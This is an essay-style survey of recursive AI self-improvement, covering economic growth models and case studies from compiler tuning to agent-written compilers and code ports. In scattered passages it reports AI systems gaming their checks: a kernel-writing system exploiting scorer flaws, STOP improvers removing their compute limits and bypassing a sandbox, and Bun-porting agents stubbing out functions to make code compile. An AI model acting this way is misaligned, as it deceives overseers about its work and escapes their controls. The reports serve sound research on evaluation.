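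According to *Until Its Time Comes*, another reply, Chiang believed that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. Hanson had said much the same about tools. Yudkowsky would probably have denied that this separates people from machines. In an earlier exchange, he wrote that it mattered little whether one agent or a hundred did the work, if they behaved coherently. A data centre could run thousands of AI researchers, which might form their own community. However, copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, whereas the many small insights Hanson described came from people who used their tools in different circumstances.

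### Chollet and the rest of the system

Yudkowsky had made that remark in reply to François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes Chollet's "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) passage by passage, with Yudkowsky's answers. Chollet maintained that intelligence is always part of a larger system, so nobody can increase it without limit in isolation. He also argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems.

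Yudkowsky agreed that problem-solving always depends on an environment. But the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern, and he pointed out that people do not live in such a world. His example was a rule for predicting coin tosses that, after M heads and N tails, gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads, or 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule works for coins with many different biases and does little harm if the coin is fair. It is therefore more general than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, even though neither can predict a sequence with no pattern.

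He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that far surpassed human players of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from a large collection of human games. This is good evidence that a machine can sometimes do without human knowledge accumulated over centuries. But the rules of Go determine who won, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. AI researchers rarely have such a fast and reliable way to score their work.

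Chollet argued that when one part of a system improves itself, the parts that have not improved come to limit the whole. This bottleneck argument is Amdahl's law applied to a loop, and it does not depend on what counts as general intelligence. If AI makes designing experiments nearly instantaneous but each experiment still takes a month, each round of the loop takes at least a month.

A slow part of the process can stop an intelligence explosion only if it remains necessary and AI can neither speed it up nor find a way around it. Yudkowsky has to assume that no such part exists, as he did when he gave his simulated engineers fast robots. Neither assumption is safe for every case. Developers sometimes replace a slow experiment with a simulation, but a simulation omits whatever its designers did not know.

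### A growth model for AI software

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It puts much of this disagreement into two numbers. Let A be the level of AI software, which they define by the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. If A doubles, developers need half as much. Let R be research effort. Apart from a constant that depends on the units,

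growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so twice the effort usually produces less than twice the progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling R makes software improve about 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then after A doubles, the same effort produces only about 0.71 times the previous growth rate.

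As long as people do all the research, R does not depend directly on A, and growth slows unless more researchers join. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more effort.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software twice as good lets those chips do twice as much research, R is proportional to A, and

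growth rate of A = A^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93. If β is 0.75 instead, the ratio is 2^(0.15), or about 1.11. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that λ is 0.6 throughout.

| β | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for the first four doublings | Months for ten doublings in total |
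|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 times as long | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | 90 |
| 0.6 | Equally long | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 1.11 times as long | 12, 13.3, 14.8, 16.4 | 200 |

These cases would be hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling takes just over 11 months in the top row and just over 13 in the bottom one. If the acceleration in the top row continued without limit, A would become infinite after about 15 years. Physical limits or a shortage of some other input would end the acceleration before then.

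The model also bears on a prediction Yudkowsky made during the debate. According to a summary of his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), a process good at improving other things should either stall or explode when people apply it to itself. He thought progress at a human pace in between was extremely unlikely. In the top row, however, software becomes about a thousand times better before the doubling time has halved. Progress can stay at an ordinary pace for years when λ and β are close. Yudkowsky could answer that there is no reason to expect them to be close, and the model alone cannot refute this because both values must come from data.

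### Scarce computing power for experiments

The table assumes that the AI researchers are the only limit on research. But researchers have to train models to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Better software can let a laboratory run more AI researchers, but it does not by itself provide more chips for their experiments.

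To include this in the model, let N be the number of AI researchers, E the computing power available for experiments, and

R = N^a · E^(1 − a).

If E is fixed and N grows in proportion to A, growth speeds up only when aλ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and a at 0.7, aλ is 0.42, so each doubling takes about 1.06 times as long as the last, compared with 0.93 times without the shortage. With these values of λ and β, growth can speed up only if a is above about 0.83.

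The shortage could be more severe than in the formula above, where more researchers always help a little. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, extra researchers contribute nothing once all the chips are in use. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the formula and 0 when each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power. At any constant value below 1, adding researchers while E stays fixed eventually has almost no effect.

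Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a model to the data. How much more of one input the companies bought when its relative price fell would indicate how readily it could replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

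Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If a small experiment reliably predicts what will work in a large model, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can support more of them. If researchers can trust only experiments near full size, the shortage of chips for experiments gets worse as models grow.

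Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could settle much of the dispute by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. If they expected little from doubling either alone but a great deal from doubling both, the bottleneck would probably be serious.

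### An estimate from 2026

Cunningham is an economist at METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems. He and Whitfill wrote in METR (2026), a short note on their paper, that they had stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, while others require full autonomy or faster-than-exponential growth. In the paper, they instead ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training chips.

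Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

- **The return to research effort.** This is λ/β in the growth model. When software improves at a steady rate, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1.
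- **The effect of AI capability on research effort.** This is the proportional increase in effective research effort when a model's score rises by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They had almost no direct evidence for it.
- **The effect of software efficiency on capability.** They estimate this at about 6.5 from past data on training computation and index scores. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

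If the return to research is 1, the unknown quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would need to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this estimate Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

To see how far AI was from this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic staff surveyed for the company's report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent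 per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

They concluded that feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself but appeared to be strengthening. In the growth model, a gain of 9 per cent per point would mean that doubling A multiplies research effort by about 1.5, whereas the earlier calculation assumed 2.

### How far the estimate could move

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average for the period. It depends on employees' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Even if engineers did become four times as productive, total research output would rise by less, because it also depends on computing power.

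An average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose, for illustration, that all of the gain came from the last eight of the 16 points. Each of those eight would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect per point has been increasing, so a low average since early 2025 is weak evidence about the next model.

The threshold is also uncertain. The threefold annual growth in software efficiency used to calculate it comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Other estimates include 2.5-fold a year for pretraining the largest models and tenfold a year for the whole development process. With the rest of the formula unchanged, 2.5-fold growth raises the threshold to about 18 per cent per point. Tenfold growth lowers it to about 7 per cent, and the estimated 9 per cent would then be enough.

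Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had increased 100-fold in six months. If total effort were growing tenfold a year while software efficiency still tripled, the threshold would be about 32 per cent. Companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and AI assistants, so outsiders cannot calculate how fast total effort is growing.

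Cunningham and colleagues also assume that better software and more training chips can replace each other. But they cite evidence suggesting that many software improvements have worked mainly at large scale. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is software quality and T is training computation. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing, because the model is too small to benefit. If real improvements were even partly like this, a laboratory with excellent AI researchers would still have to wait for more chips.

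The calculation leaves out one source of acceleration. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which companies use to buy more chips and data, so AI progress could speed up even if the software loop alone remained below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues omitted these economic effects mainly for simplicity, and because they expected them to work more slowly.

METR's note describes the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. Cunningham and Whitfill considered several reasons why an acceleration might fade, found none of the evidence overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is most useful for identifying what to measure, above all how much an improvement in AI adds to total research output.

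An acceleration would also affect Hanson's concern about one competitor pulling ahead. If software takes a year to double in quality, a laboratory six months behind has software about 70 per cent as good as the leader's. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same six-month lag leaves it with software only a quarter as good. Leaks and copying would have to happen faster to keep the gap in quality the same.

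### Spurts in the parts that are easy to improve

Cunningham and colleagues also apply the idea of a bottleneck to training. Suppose training involves two processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, the other process eventually limits the total gain. Progress may accelerate for a while and then stall, unless AI also begins to improve the other process. Gains are also limited when a process has little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

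They therefore expect growth in spurts, with the largest gains where people or programs can easily check a proposed change. Changes that make a trained model run faster are easy to check because a test can compare the model's speed and output before and after. A new architecture, the basic design of a neural network, is harder to judge because researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether it is better.

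An AI system might become very good at mathematics, programming and improving its own algorithms without becoming much better at work that can't be tested quickly. The software loop could then accelerate while the wider economy changed slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a system working on narrow problems might still discover a method that helps with everything else, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

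## 2020–2025: learning systems enter compilers, kernels and chip design

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where people or programs can easily check a change, and engineers had started with such problems. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) lists 39 cases in which AI systems helped improve AI, from language models that wrote prompts for other models to systems that designed circuits for AI chips. The best-known engineering projects used versions of one method.

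1. A system proposes a change to a program or design.
2. An automatic scorer tests the changed version.
3. The system keeps the best proposals and varies them to produce more.

EURISKO had designed its Traveller fleets in much the same way, but it made changes by following explicit rules. The newer systems used neural networks, which scores can guide in two ways. Reinforcement learning uses each score to adjust the network, so that it gradually makes better proposals. In an evolutionary search, the network can stay the same while the scores determine which earlier programs it is given to improve.

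### A learned decision inside LLVM

LLVM is a set of compiler components that many programming languages share. It performs inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This removes the overhead of the call and may allow further simplifications, but copying a long function into many places makes the program larger. Each choice also affects later ones. Engineers had spent years tuning LLVM's rules for when to inline.

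Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, replaced the rules for making programs small with a neural network. They chose size over speed because size is easy to measure and does not vary between runs. Ideally, the score for inlining a function would be

caller's size before − caller's size after + function's size, if the compiler can now delete the original.

Suppose copying a 30-byte function into its caller increases the caller from 100 bytes to 120. If nothing else calls the function, the compiler can delete the original, and the program shrinks by 10 bytes. Otherwise, the program grows by 20 bytes. Training could not use this calculation directly, because the compiler doesn't know the final machine-code sizes when it has to decide whether to copy the function.

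The network made programs up to 7 per cent smaller than LLVM's existing size-saving mode did, and the code became part of the main LLVM project. The network chooses only whether to inline, while ordinary compiler code does the inlining, so a poor choice can make a program larger but should not make it incorrect. Engineers train and freeze the network before release, so the compiler still gives the same output for the same source, as the comparison at the end of a bootstrap requires.

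Trofin and colleagues gave up the ability to read the reasons for each of the network's decisions. If the network causes a problem shortly before a release, engineers can return to an earlier network or the old rules for the affected code. They rarely need to retrain it, because it kept working on programs after months of changes to their code.

Other researchers extended the approach in *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023), which connects LLVM to learned models for four kinds of decision, including which values to keep in a processor's fastest storage. These models improve the compiler, but helping it produce smaller programs does not make the models better at finding the next improvement.

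### Chip layouts and a disputed gain

Chip designers have to arrange large blocks, such as memory units, before finishing the wiring. The arrangement affects the chip's speed, power use and area. Google researchers introduced a reinforcement learning system for this task in 2020, published it in *Nature* in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip. It places the blocks one at a time and receives a score for the complete layout. The score uses quick estimates of wire length and crowding, because finishing the design after every attempt would take too long.

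Cheng, Kahng and colleagues write in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that the *Nature* paper claimed to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours. Google released code in 2022, but Cheng and colleagues found that it came with no dataset and was not enough to reproduce the results.

In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) argued that two independent evaluations had filled in the missing details and found the method worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a much older method that makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as the search continues. In September 2023, *Nature* attached an editor's note to the Google paper and withdrew a commentary praising it. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that the commentary's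 author, Andrew Kahng, had also reviewed the paper and since changed his assessment.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had not run the published method. According to the reply, the critics skipped pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier layouts, and used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many GPUs to train the network. They also stopped training too early and chose circuits unlike modern chips. These are serious objections to a test of a learning system, although the missing dataset made it hard for outsiders to repeat Google's training.

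According to Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google said *Nature* had completed its investigation in April 2024 and found entirely in the company's favour. The journal removed its note that September. It also published an addendum, which, according to the encyclopedia entry *AlphaChip (controversy)*, disclosed that the study had used coordinates from commercial design software. Part of the layouts' quality might therefore have come from that software.

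*That Chip Has Sailed* reports that Google used the layouts in three further generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the company's AI chips, and in its Axion processors. It also claims that AlphaChip laid out more blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin with each TPU generation. This is good evidence that the layouts were fit to manufacture, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was the best way to produce them. One critic told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself.

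A later comparison shows that a layout can do well on a quick estimate and still produce a disappointing chip. Wang et al. (2025), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested six AI placement methods on 20 circuits and measured the power, performance and area of the final designs. They found the results unsatisfactory, partly because the methods neglected regularity and the flow of data through the chip.

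### Shorter sorting routines

Sorting routines are much easier to test than chip layouts. In 2023, DeepMind introduced AlphaDev, which used reinforcement learning to write routines for sorting a few items, one low-level instruction at a time. Each routine was scored on whether it sorted test inputs correctly and how fast it ran. DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70 per cent on short sequences, but only about 1.7 per cent on sequences of more than 250,000 items. A large sort uses the short routines repeatedly but spends most of its time on other work.

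AlphaDev's routines became part of LLVM's standard C++ library, so programs could benefit without changes to their source code. AlphaDev had to build the routines from individual instructions, but the language models that came into use soon afterwards could edit whole files in ordinary programming languages.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, applied such models to a wide range of problems. A search proceeds as follows.

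1. An engineer provides a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that scores each new version.
2. AlphaEvolve selects a program from its database, along with others that may offer useful ideas, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. Google's Gemini models propose edits. In 2025, AlphaEvolve used a fast model to produce many ideas and a more capable one for occasional better suggestions.
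4. The scorer tries each edited program on easy tests first and gives harder tests only to those that do well.
5. Promising programs go into the database, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the highest scorers.

Testing a single program in AlphaEvolve's search can take around 100 hours of computing time. Novikov and colleagues found that results got worse when they gave the models the same starting program every time, removed the background information from the prompt, or used only a small model. The last result matters for a self-improvement loop because it suggests that a better Gemini would make AlphaEvolve better at improving the tools used to train Gemini.

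Google tried it on four parts of its own tool chain.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Scorer | Measured gain | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for assigning jobs to data-centre machines | A simulator using past workloads | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | All of Google's data centres |
| A rule for dividing up matrix multiplications | Running time on real TPUs | Kernel 23% faster on average; Gemini training time down 1% | Gemini training |
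| An arithmetic circuit | Area and power, with checks that its function was unchanged | Removed unnecessary bits; no percentage reported | Added to the design of a later TPU |
| Compiler-generated code for attention, a central operation in language models | Running time, with checks against the original code | Main kernel 32% faster; surrounding code 15% faster | None reported |

The circuit change may have made little difference to the finished chip, because other design software later found the same saving independently. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, but this did not produce the gain in Gemini training.

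### From 23 per cent to 1 per cent

That gain came from better tiling. A kernel divides a large matrix multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles, to balance time spent on arithmetic against time spent moving data. The best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. Engineers either searched for a good size whenever the matrices changed shape, which interrupted their research, or spent months writing a general rule.

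AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the kernel's tile sizes. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave half the shapes to the search and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on shapes the search had not used. AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, so the mathematical operation stayed the same.

The two published gains make it possible to estimate how much of Gemini's training time the kernel had occupied. If it became 1.23 times as fast, it saved 1 − 1/1.23, or about 18.7 per cent, of its own running time. Let f be its original share of the whole run. Then

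f × 0.187 = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.053.

The kernel therefore took about 5 per cent of the time. In a 1,000-hour training run, it would have taken about 53 hours before the change and 43 afterwards. The other 947 hours would have stayed the same, so the new total would have been about 990 hours.

This estimate is rough. If "23 per cent" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23 per cent, f is about 4.3 per cent. Rounding matters more, because a saving of anything from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent would round to 1. If the 23 per cent is instead a gain in speed, that range puts f between about 3 and 8 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the average gain across matrix shapes matches the gain in a real training run.

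Even an infinitely fast kernel would make the whole run only about 5.6 per cent faster, according to the formula for a partial speed-up. A second 23 per cent improvement would save about eight hours, compared with ten for the first, because the kernel would already take less time.

Saving one per cent of a large training run is worthwhile, but it would do little for the next model's capability even if developers used all of the saving for more training. That would add less than a tenth of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the effect of software efficiency. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each pass through the feedback loop takes months.

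The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that work on the kernel fell from several months to days, while Google DeepMind says in its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that it fell from weeks to days. Faster work would let the same engineers improve many more parts of the tool chain. Twenty successive cuts of 1 per cent in training time would reduce it by about 18 per cent. But engineers would have to find twenty parts with room for improvement and write a reliable scorer for each.

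Google has used AlphaEvolve more widely since then. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind calls the system a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs and says that one of its circuits is part of their silicon. It also credits the system with ideas for compiler optimisations that reduced the storage software needs by nearly 9 per cent, a newer result in the area where MLGO began. These are the company's own accounts. In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026), by which time other agents were writing whole tools.

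### Speed-ups that depend on the test

Researchers outside Google needed a common way to compare systems that write kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks drawn from PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Its main measure, fast_p, is the percentage of generated kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as a baseline. If a system writes one kernel for each task, and 50 of its 250 kernels are correct and faster than the baseline, its fast₁ score is 20 per cent. If ten of those 50 are more than twice as fast, its fast₂ score is 4 per cent.

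The result depends on what counts as correct. Computers round numbers, so the test has to allow small differences from the expected answer. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the permitted difference from 0.01 to 0.0001 for its own experiments. If the expected answer is 1, a result of 1.005 passes under the original limit but fails under the stricter one. *The FM Agent* also increased the number of timed runs from ten to 128, so an apparent gain is less likely to be due to chance.

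Reported speed-ups also depend on the baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that language models could beat PyTorch on some tasks when PyTorch ran operations one at a time. Those tasks spent most of their time moving data, which the models could reduce by combining operations. Where arithmetic took most of the time, the models rarely beat PyTorch's automatic compiler. A developer who already uses that compiler would gain nothing from many of the reported speed-ups.

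In 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, withdrew claims of large kernel speed-ups after its system exploited weaknesses in the scorer. Several research groups have also found weaknesses in KernelBench's correctness tests, according to *KernelBench-Verified*. By October 2026, *D2K-Bench* (2026) cited at least four newer kernel benchmarks.

A sound scorer can also cover too few cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that classify a model's internal activity. The search closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best one. But results on data kept out of the search often lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was improving. The researchers had to find out why and rerun the search, so people still had to check what the automatic process had learned.

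### Programs that rewrite their own scaffolding

Scaffolding, like kernels and compilers, is a tool around a model. It is the code that sets a language model's prompts, controls which tools the model may use and processes its answers. Researchers can let a model rewrite this code without the expense of retraining it.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It asked a language model for several better versions of some other program, scored them and returned the best. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. To judge a new improver, I, they used it on a set of tasks and averaged the results:

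û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)).

Here u is a task's scoring function, s is the starting solution and L is the language model. At each round, the current improver produces the next:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

With GPT-4 as the model, new versions of the improver used established search methods, including simulated annealing. Zelikman and colleagues developed the improver on one puzzle, in which a program must infer a hidden rule from examples, some of them mislabeled. After four rounds, they tried one of the better improvers on five other tasks.

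| Task | Starting solution | With the original improver | With the rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing grids of text | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying many logical conditions (3SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network into two parts | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The original puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

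The rewritten improver had learned a better way to search, which improved results on every task, though only slightly on the facilities task. But the loop depended on a language model that it could not change. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, performance on the original puzzle declined from round to round.

Zelikman and colleagues first put limits on the improver's computing budget in the prompt, but later versions of the improver removed them. The researchers then moved the limits into the scoring function, much as Lenat had put some of EURISKO's code out of reach of its heuristics. They also found that some generated code bypassed the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it.

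STOP was a research experiment on small problems. Two years later, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to larger programming tasks. Its system tests each change after making it, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof beforehand. The system starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files.

1. The system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
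2. The agent examines records of its performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents allows a feature to prove useful several generations later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents' changes included better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions.

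The underlying language models stayed fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes, and either it or OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the test tasks, so the whole gain came from making better use of existing models. People wrote the procedure for choosing parents and managing the archive, and the agents could not edit it.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with one in which the original agent made all the changes. The self-improving version did better, which suggests that improved agents were better at producing further improvements. Neither Lenat nor Pitrat had measured such an effect. The comparison does not show how long the effect would continue. Also, if the same tasks are used to select the best of many agents and to measure its performance, the result will be somewhat inflated. But the features also helped with other models and tasks, so selection alone probably does not explain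 the gain.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. An agent can be good at programming without being good at producing successors, so this measure suits self-improvement better than the agent's own programming skill does. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while it works on a task.

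In an earlier experiment, described in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022) trained a small network to edit the code that defined its own design. In each of ten rounds, the network proposed eight versions of itself. The researchers trained each one briefly, kept the best and trained that version further. But they had taught the network to make random changes to a few settings, such as its number of layers, so most of the improvement came from selecting the changes that happened to help.

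Repeating such a process with a large model would take far more computing, because each serious proposal might need another training run. Zhang and colleagues said their agents could in principle rewrite training code too, but left this for later because of the computing it would require. A-Evolve-Training has since done part of that work.

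## 2026: agents write whole compilers, training code and circuits

AlphaEvolve changed small parts that engineers had marked out, such as the tiling rule for one kernel. In 2026, developers began having AI agents write whole tools. Dozens of copies of a model could work on the same code for days, writing it far faster than anyone could read it. Engineers therefore spent much of their time finding something to check the result against.

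### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust, without Internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

Carlini put each agent in a loop, so that a new session began as soon as the last one ended.

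1. The agent claims a task, such as compiling "if" statements, by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control software makes the second choose another.
2. It works on its own copy of the code, merges in the other agents' changes and uploads the result.
3. It removes the claim, and a fresh session starts with no memory of the previous one except the notes in the files.

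No agent directed the others. Most picked the next obvious problem, though Carlini gave a few of them ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

The finished compiler could build a working version of Linux for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini had given earlier models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real program.

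### GCC as the reference

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He wrote that they had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. But compiling Linux is one large job, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work.

He solved this with GCC, which already compiled Linux correctly. A script compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. Halving the number of possible files each time finds one bad file among 1,024 in ten builds. This let different agents look for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those required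 another method.

This check requires the two compilers to produce working code, but not the same machine code. It would also miss any fault that both compilers shared, or any shared hidden property of the kind Thompson described.

With every optimisation switched on, the new compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with them all switched off. An early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors needs code of at most 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's code for that stage took more than 60, so it called GCC instead. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had bugs. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed.

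Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he was generally impressed and thought that rewriting and translating existing software was becoming work for AI.

Carlini built the compiler to find the limits of the model, not to use in Anthropic's tool chain. It compiles C but is written in Rust, so it cannot compile its own source, as a bootstrapped compiler would. He was excited by the result but also uneasy. He had once tested companies' products for security holes, and he worried that programmers would see software pass its tests and release it without ever verifying it themselves.

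### Porting Bun in 11 days

Anthropic did put the next project, a rewrite of Bun, to use. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains how he moved it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so this is an insider's account.

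Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and tried the resulting guide on three files. Then up to 64 agents worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults without seeing the translator's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and the agents spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then failing tests.

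Sumner could check the port because Bun already had a large test suite, written in a third language, TypeScript. The suite made nearly 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. Eleven days after the work began, the port passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests removed or skipped. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

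The agents did not always do what he meant. When asked to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty ones, which let the code compile. He changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds. He watched the process for most of the 11 days and read much of the code himself.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for instance, a call inside an assertion always runs. The port used a kind of Rust assertion that the compiler leaves out of the released version, so the call no longer ran there. The agents also copied at least one old mistake from the Zig code. A reference of this kind can show that new software behaves like the old, but not that the old behaviour was right.

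Sumner says Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026. Willison's findings support this: in July he found a Bun version number in his own copy that was higher than any in Bun's regular releases. This comes close to a bootstrap, because agents running on the old Bun wrote the new one, and later agents run on the new one. But the later agents gained little. Claude Code's typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner says that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change.

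### Models that work on their own running costs

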